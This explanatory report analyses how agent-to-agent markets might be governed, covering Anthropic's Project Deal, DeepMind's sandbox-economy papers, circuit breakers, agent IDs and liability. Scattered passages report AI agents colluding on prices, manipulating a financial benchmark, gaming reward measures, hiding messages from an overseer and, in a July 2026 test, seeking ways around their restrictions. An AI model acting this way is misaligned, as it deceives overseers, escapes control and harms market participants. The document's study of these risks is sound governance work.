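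Open connection could also weaken dominant companies. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research paper, points out that people often stay with a tax adviser to avoid explaining their finances to a new one. An assistant could explain them instead. If assistants could also deal directly with hotels and shops, platforms such as Amazon and Expedia would lose some of their power over customers and sellers and have to compete harder.

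Rothschild and colleagues worry about the alternative, "agentic walled gardens", in which a few large companies decide which agents may deal with one another. These companies could filter out fraudulent agents and insure users against mistakes, but they could also take large profits and shut out rivals. A containment policy that relied on a few approved gatekeepers might create such companies. But the easy switching that makes platforms compete also lets depositors empty a bank, so a policy has to distinguish between markets where switching is healthy and those where it is dangerous.

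Other researchers also expect much lower bargaining costs. Obadia (2026), in a research program for the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists, predicts a dramatic fall, with results that depend on whether agents work within platforms or across them. These claims are still mostly forecasts.

### Agents trading for real people

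Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some direct evidence. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend in a week-long market for their own belongings. A Claude model interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then did all the negotiating without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners exchanged the actual goods. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

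Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. The average price in the market was about $20. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

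People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as no less fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. This counts against Krier's expectation that users will quickly identify and abandon bad agents. It also supports Hammond and colleagues' worry about agentic inequality, in which people with stronger agents gain at the expense of those with weaker ones.

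The experiment is modest evidence for the benefits, since Anthropic did not compare the agents with people haggling for themselves. The participants were also volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues and using money they had been given. A market of competing firms might be much harsher. But the experiment suggests that containment is the wrong remedy for this kind of inequality. If the market had been closed, people with Haiku would also have lost their deals, while giving everyone an equally good agent would have removed the disadvantage.

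### Regulating a connection without closing it

Hammond and colleagues do suggest a set of controls on how agents connect. They model several of these on the stock market, where exchanges automatically halt trading for a time when prices move too sharply. The invented bank could similarly stop transfers for an hour once 5 had left in a day. Its staff would have that hour to find a loan, and the bank would remain open to agents at other times. But agents that foresee a halt have a reason to leave before it begins. Hammond and colleagues also mention making systems pause their interactions when their behavior crosses a set threshold, or return to their earlier strategies.

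Staggered updates address the danger that many copies of a model will do the same thing at once. Suppose a new version of an assistant is better at finding high interest rates and would move 40 out of the bank on the day it came out. If the developer released it to a tenth of users each week, the bank would lose 4 a week. Its cash would last two and a half weeks, which might be long enough for the bank to sell loans at a fair price.

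Regulators could also limit how many agents interact in the most important systems, either directly or through a fee like the ones some cities charge drivers at busy times. The fee could be small. A customer who moves $10,000 to gain half a percentage point of interest earns an extra $50 a year, or about 14 cents a day. A $1 fee for transfers at the busiest times would be enough to make her assistant wait until the next day, and she would still get nearly all the benefit. The fee would do little in a panic, though, when customers fear losing the whole $10,000.

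Agent IDs leave a connection open but make it possible to trace who is responsible for what passes through it. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares them to the system that tracks ships' positions and owners. In the design that Hadfield and colleagues describe, an ID works like a license plate. A registry can trace an agent's principal if the agent causes harm, but the ID doesn't reveal the principal to everyone. Checks would be stricter for riskier actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. A working system would also have to track agents that copy themselves, split or merge.

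The ability to undo an agent's actions could stop a mistake from escalating. For example, a bank might hold large transfers for a day so that either side could cancel them. But reversibility can also cause trouble, as in the restaurant problem, which arises because diners can cancel for free.

Liability rules would change the incentives of the firm that earns 3 and leaves others to bear nearly all of a cost of 5. If it had to pay for the damage, it would connect only where the gain was worth the risk. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be unclear who answers for a single agent and how to divide the blame among several. Courts can already partly address the second problem through joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the wrongdoers. Srinivasan (2026) explains why this may not be enough. A California law, AB 316, bars companies from arguing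 that "the AI did it", but it doesn't settle which company is responsible when three companies' systems interact. Liability therefore depends partly on IDs and logs, because a court needs records of what each agent did, and most multi-agent systems don't keep them in enough detail.

Finally, Hammond and colleagues want safety-critical systems to fail gracefully, which means gradually and without bringing down others. If a bank's automated service broke down, for instance, the bank could fall back on slower transfers that its staff approve. They also recommend minimum standards that let different companies' systems work together, so that users aren't locked in to one provider. This proposal would open more connections between systems.

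The Cooperative AI Foundation came closer to arguing for containment in 2026, when it held a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The foundation's *New Memo*, which announced the resulting document in September, lists five areas for action: identifying agents, evaluating them together, monitoring them, reporting incidents and rewarding responsible behavior. Under monitoring, it calls for "automated containment mechanisms" that can respond at the speed of AI systems. Such mechanisms would cut a link between agents when something goes wrong, whereas a policy of separation would not allow the link in the first place.

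An emergency brake needs a threshold. The memo is titled *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, but the announcement gives no figure. For the invented bank, the threshold would have to be above the 5 that leaves in an ordinary month and below the 10 it holds in cash. A network of agents may offer no such margin, because a phase transition can come without warning. Someone also needs the authority to set the threshold and to use the brake on other companies' agents. *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's notice for a follow-up seminar, still listed as an open question which actors should develop, carry out and oversee such measures.

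## DeepMind's sandbox economy compared with the report

An emergency brake works only after something has gone wrong. Governments and companies could also decide in advance how closely to connect agent markets to the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers published seven months after Hammond and colleagues' report, offers a way to think about that choice. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. A sandbox economy's permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. Its origin is intentional if someone designs it, and emergent if it develops unplanned as more people use agents.

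These two dimensions allow four combinations. Assistants that shop in ordinary online stores with their users' credit cards would form an emergent and permeable economy, which in practice means that agents take part in the human economy. Anthropic's Project Deal was intentional and permeable, because the company designed the market and its employees handed over real belongings. The laboratory market in which Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices was intentional and impermeable, because no real customer paid those prices. An emergent and impermeable economy could arise if agents inside a company began paying one another in leftover computing credits that no shop accepts. Tomašev and colleagues think some separation may arise without a plan, for example if people and agents find it hard to do business with each other.

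The word "sandbox" is confusing here because its two older meanings suggest something sealed or supervised, and a sandbox economy doesn't have to be either. Programmers use the word for a sealed environment in which they run software they don't trust. Regulators use it for a scheme in which firms try out a new product under supervision. Tomašev and colleagues recommend such schemes for testing small agent economies, such as one that manages a university campus's energy grid.

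### How permeable, and who decides

DeepMind's researchers treat the sandbox's permeability as a variable to set, probably sector by sector. For example, agents might have to pass tests in an impermeable sandbox before entering a high-risk sector but not a low-risk one. The researchers don't want to seal agents off, as the programmers' meaning of "sandbox" might suggest. They write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses to be worth having. But they also describe a large degree of insulation, and possibly full impermeability, as a key reason for designing such an economy at all. If nothing changes, the researchers expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident.

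Insulation also depends on how much of the economy moves into the sandbox. If 2% of a country's trade runs through agent markets, the other 98% can mostly carry on when those markets fail. At 60%, even a perfect barrier would not help much, because people outside would depend on the services that had stopped.

Tomašev and colleagues say that permeability can be controlled, but that no single actor controls it. Suppose ten banks serve a city and one refuses payments from agents, so the agents use the other nine. The cautious bank loses their business, and it still suffers if an agent market collapses, because it has lent money to the other nine. The researchers cite the economist Thomas Schelling, whose best-known example of such a problem is the ice hockey helmet. Players may go without one as long as their rivals do, even if they would vote for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Deliberately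 setting the permeability of an agent economy therefore requires a common rule, without which the accidental outcome happens by default.

### The tools

The tool aimed most directly at permeability is a separate currency for agents. They would trade in it at full speed, but converting it into ordinary money would involve some human oversight. Suppose agents hold a million tokens worth $1 each, and the exchange converts at most 20,000 a day. If a fault makes every agent try to cash out at noon, no more than $20,000 gets through by midnight, and the exchange's staff have time to find the fault. But the limit protects outsiders better than the tokens' owners. If the tokens lose 80% of their value, the owners are $800,000 poorer, whether or not they can convert them. Like a trading halt, a daily limit also gives agents a reason to cash out early.

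Auctions would share out scarce resources such as computing time or access to data. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user starts with the same number of tokens, and the result counts as fair if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover tokens to their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 tokens. Ana values a fast computing slot at 70 and a dataset at 30, while Ben values them at 40 and 60. If each item goes to the higher bidder at the other's price, Ana pays 40 for the slot and Ben pays 30 for the dataset. Ana's slot and remaining 60 tokens are worth 130 to her, while Ben's dataset and remaining 70 tokens would be worth only 100 to her. Ben likewise values his own share at 130 and Ana's at 100.

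But equal budgets don't remove the advantage of having a better agent. Everyone in Project Deal started with $100, but people with the stronger model got better prices. Tomašev and colleagues accept that better agents may bid more effectively, and that people without an agent would need some other way to have their wishes counted.

In a "mission economy", a term from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, public bodies choose a goal and shape markets to serve it. A city might pay agents in tokens for each unit of electricity they save. The researchers concede that mission-oriented policies have not yet produced results in many of the areas where people have proposed them, and that an agent may collect a reward without advancing the goal. A mission also needs a measure of success, and capable agents will study that measure, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

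Verifiable credentials are digital certificates that reveal any tampering. A marketplace might sign one stating that a seller's agent has completed 500 sales. The seller's agent keeps the certificate, and a buyer's agent can check the signature before trading, though the certificate is only as reliable as the marketplace. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules. Another kind of credential would prove that each account belongs to a different person, so that one person couldn't collect starting allowances for a thousand agents. An agent could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget, which a seller might otherwise use to set the price.

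The currency controls how much crosses the boundary, and credentials can control who crosses it. Auctions and missions mainly affect what agents do inside it, so they would be useful even in an economy with no boundary.

### What a less permeable boundary would do

Matija Franklin, Joel Leibo and Iason Gabriel co-wrote both documents. Hammond and colleagues classify what goes wrong among agents, while Tomašev and colleagues, in the later paper, spend much of their space on the benefits and treat the boundary around the agents as something to design. They cite the earlier report when presenting the 2010 flash crash as a warning of the harm that could spread beyond a permeable sandbox. They say trading algorithms triggered the crash, but research cited in the earlier report found otherwise.

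Neither document goes through the taxonomy to show which problems a tighter boundary would solve. The table below does this for a boundary that slows and inspects traffic without stopping it.

| Failure or risk factor | What the boundary would improve | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Fewer blocked services outside | Clashes inside, and slower communication across the boundary |
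| Conflict | Less harm to bystanders | The conflict itself |
| Collusion | Very little | Higher prices, which principals pay |
| Information asymmetries | Some false claims caught at the gate | False prices that outsiders rely on |
| Network effects | Slower spread of errors and malicious messages | Shared errors of one model on both sides |
| Selection pressures | Less early cheating of real customers | Exploitative agents that later leave |
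| Destabilizing dynamics | Weaker loops between the two economies | Loops that run entirely inside |
| Commitment and trust | Promises that credentials make believable | Threats that are just as believable |
| Emergent agency | Fewer outside resources within a group's reach | The group's ability to form |
| Multi-agent security | Fewer routes for an attack | A gate that is itself worth attacking |

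The boundary helps most against contagion. Suppose that a crash destroys 100 inside the sandbox, and that each economy passes a fraction p of every loss on to the other. The human economy first loses 100p. Part of that loss passes back to the sandbox, part of that returns to the human economy, and so on, so the human economy loses 100p/(1 − p²) in total. That is about 474 if p is 0.9 and about 33 if p is 0.3. Cutting permeability by two thirds therefore cuts the human economy's loss by 93%, because it also reduces the losses that pass back and forth. Real economies don't pass on losses in fixed proportions, but the example shows why partial insulation can be useful.

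Collusion gets through because it looks like normal trade. If hotels' agents inside the sandbox agree to charge 120 tokens for a room that would cost 100 in a competitive market, guests pay 20% more, but the gate has no unusual event to detect. A tighter boundary could even help the hotels by keeping out new rivals, and permanent identities and shared records would make it easier to spot and punish a hotel that cut its price.

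False information can also cross the sandbox's boundary when no money does. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a trading agent trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published figure that other people use to settle contracts. If firms outside the sandbox based contracts on its prices, a manipulated price would cost them money even if the exchange were closed.

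The boundary also cannot stop an error that already exists on both sides. This can happen when the same model runs both the buyers' agents in the sandbox and the accounts department of a firm outside it. If the automated check at the boundary uses that model too, it may miss the error. The remedy is to use a greater variety of models.

The effect on selection is harder to predict. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may learn to exploit one another, and that this behavior is contained in an impermeable sandbox but amounts to real fraud in a permeable one. A closed market is therefore a good place to discover it, but if a developer then releases whichever agents earned the most, the market will have selected for exploitation. An experiment cited by Hammond and colleagues suggests that the choice of model matters. Researchers had agents play a repeated game and passed successful strategies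 from one generation to the next. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and fell. These are old models and a simple game, but the result supports checking how agents treat one another, as well as how much they earn, before they leave a closed market.

### A stronger call for insulation

The DeepMind researchers took a firmer tone in December 2025. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write in *Distributional AGI Safety* that an agent market "must operate within a controlled environment", separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through vetted channels, and people would check code, payments and messages before any of these affected the real world. Sébastien Krier, who had argued for letting agents bargain freely, is one of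 the paper's five authors.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, the researchers' main worry shifts from a market crash to a network of agents that together amount to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as one system, but this paper considers a "patchwork" of specialized agents. To write a financial report, for example, a coordinating agent might ask one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyze them, though none could write the report alone. With enough specialists, a network might be able to do almost anything, and people might not notice because there would be no single system to test. The July 2026 incident gives this idea some support, since the agents did things together that none could have done alone. But they did so in one narrow field,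 and the researchers would look for such abilities across a wide range of tasks before calling a network an AGI.

Even this paper does not propose a sealed market. It describes a "leakage problem" in which an agent market is valuable because it affects the real world, but every channel through which it does so can also let dangerous capabilities out. It therefore proposes a permeable sandbox in which designers define, monitor and control each channel. Because the paper starts from a closed economy and considers which channels to open, anyone who wants a connection has to justify it. The earlier paper started from an open economy and considered where to add insulation.

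DeepMind's proposal also goes further in regulating what happens inside the sandbox. Software would search trading records for supposedly independent sellers whose prices move together, and agents would put down a deposit that they lose if an overseer finds that they cheated. These deposits may have to be large. If cheating earns 10 and overseers catch one cheat in five, the deposit must exceed 50 to make cheating unprofitable, which a large firm can afford more easily than a small one. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading at secret thresholds, so that agents couldn't stay just below them. Firewalls would divide the market into compartments, and each agent would also run in its own sandbox.

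The researchers rely on several layers of defense because they expect each one to fail sometimes. If four layers each miss one danger in ten, and they miss independently, only one danger in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four miss the same dangers, one in ten gets through. The researchers state the condition that the layers fail independently, which is hard to meet if AI systems built on a few similar models do much of the checking.

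### Who runs the gate

Strict rules can put careful firms at a disadvantage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. The next time, fewer turn back. They conclude that people should invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in aligning each family of agents. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for separating powers in agent economies, similarly warns against safety certification that penalizes those who comply.

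A boundary can change these incentives if access depends on good conduct. If buyers in the harbor took fish only from boats that heeded warnings, the ten boats would have a reason to turn back. But they could still sell their catch in another harbor, just as agents that one bank refuses can go to the other nine.

Someone also has to control access, and that power is a risk. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central infrastructure and disable its protections or turn them into weapons. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, is persuaded by DeepMind's warning about an accidental economy but rejects a single sovereign to govern it. He thinks a few platforms will more likely each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather have different institutions hold different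 powers, as they do in markets. For example, one body could set the thresholds for halting trade, another could order the halt, and a court could hear from those who lost money. He judges governance by whether a person harmed by the combined behavior of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

Baronchelli also gives a reason to doubt that credentials are enough. In an experiment he worked on, language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent had shown that preference individually, so checking each agent separately would not have revealed it. If agents were agreeing on prices or contract terms instead, a market could settle on terms that nobody chose and that appear in no credential. Dividing powers among several institutions would at least give people somewhere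 to challenge those terms, though several institutions may take longer than one to agree on an urgent halt.

### If the boundary leaks

Every boundary of this kind will let something through. Edward Elgar Publishing's *Nobody's Decision* (2026) describes a swarm of models that "escaped the digital boundaries set by humans". Inspecting messages won't catch everything either. In a 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Human reviewers can't catch the rest alone, because agents may produce more transactions than people can read.

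But a leaky boundary can still give engineers more time to respond to a fault. Suppose losses from the fault double every ten minutes when agents can trade freely with the outside world, and every hour when their trades pass through a gate. If engineers need two hours to find the fault, losses grow 4,096-fold without the gate and fourfold with it.

The extra time helps only if someone is watching and has the authority to act, and OpenAI's test in July 2026 lacked its usual monitoring. The agents in that test were also looking for a way around their restrictions, which makes them a harder case than a market panic. A slow exchange delays only the agents that use it, not one that has found another way out.
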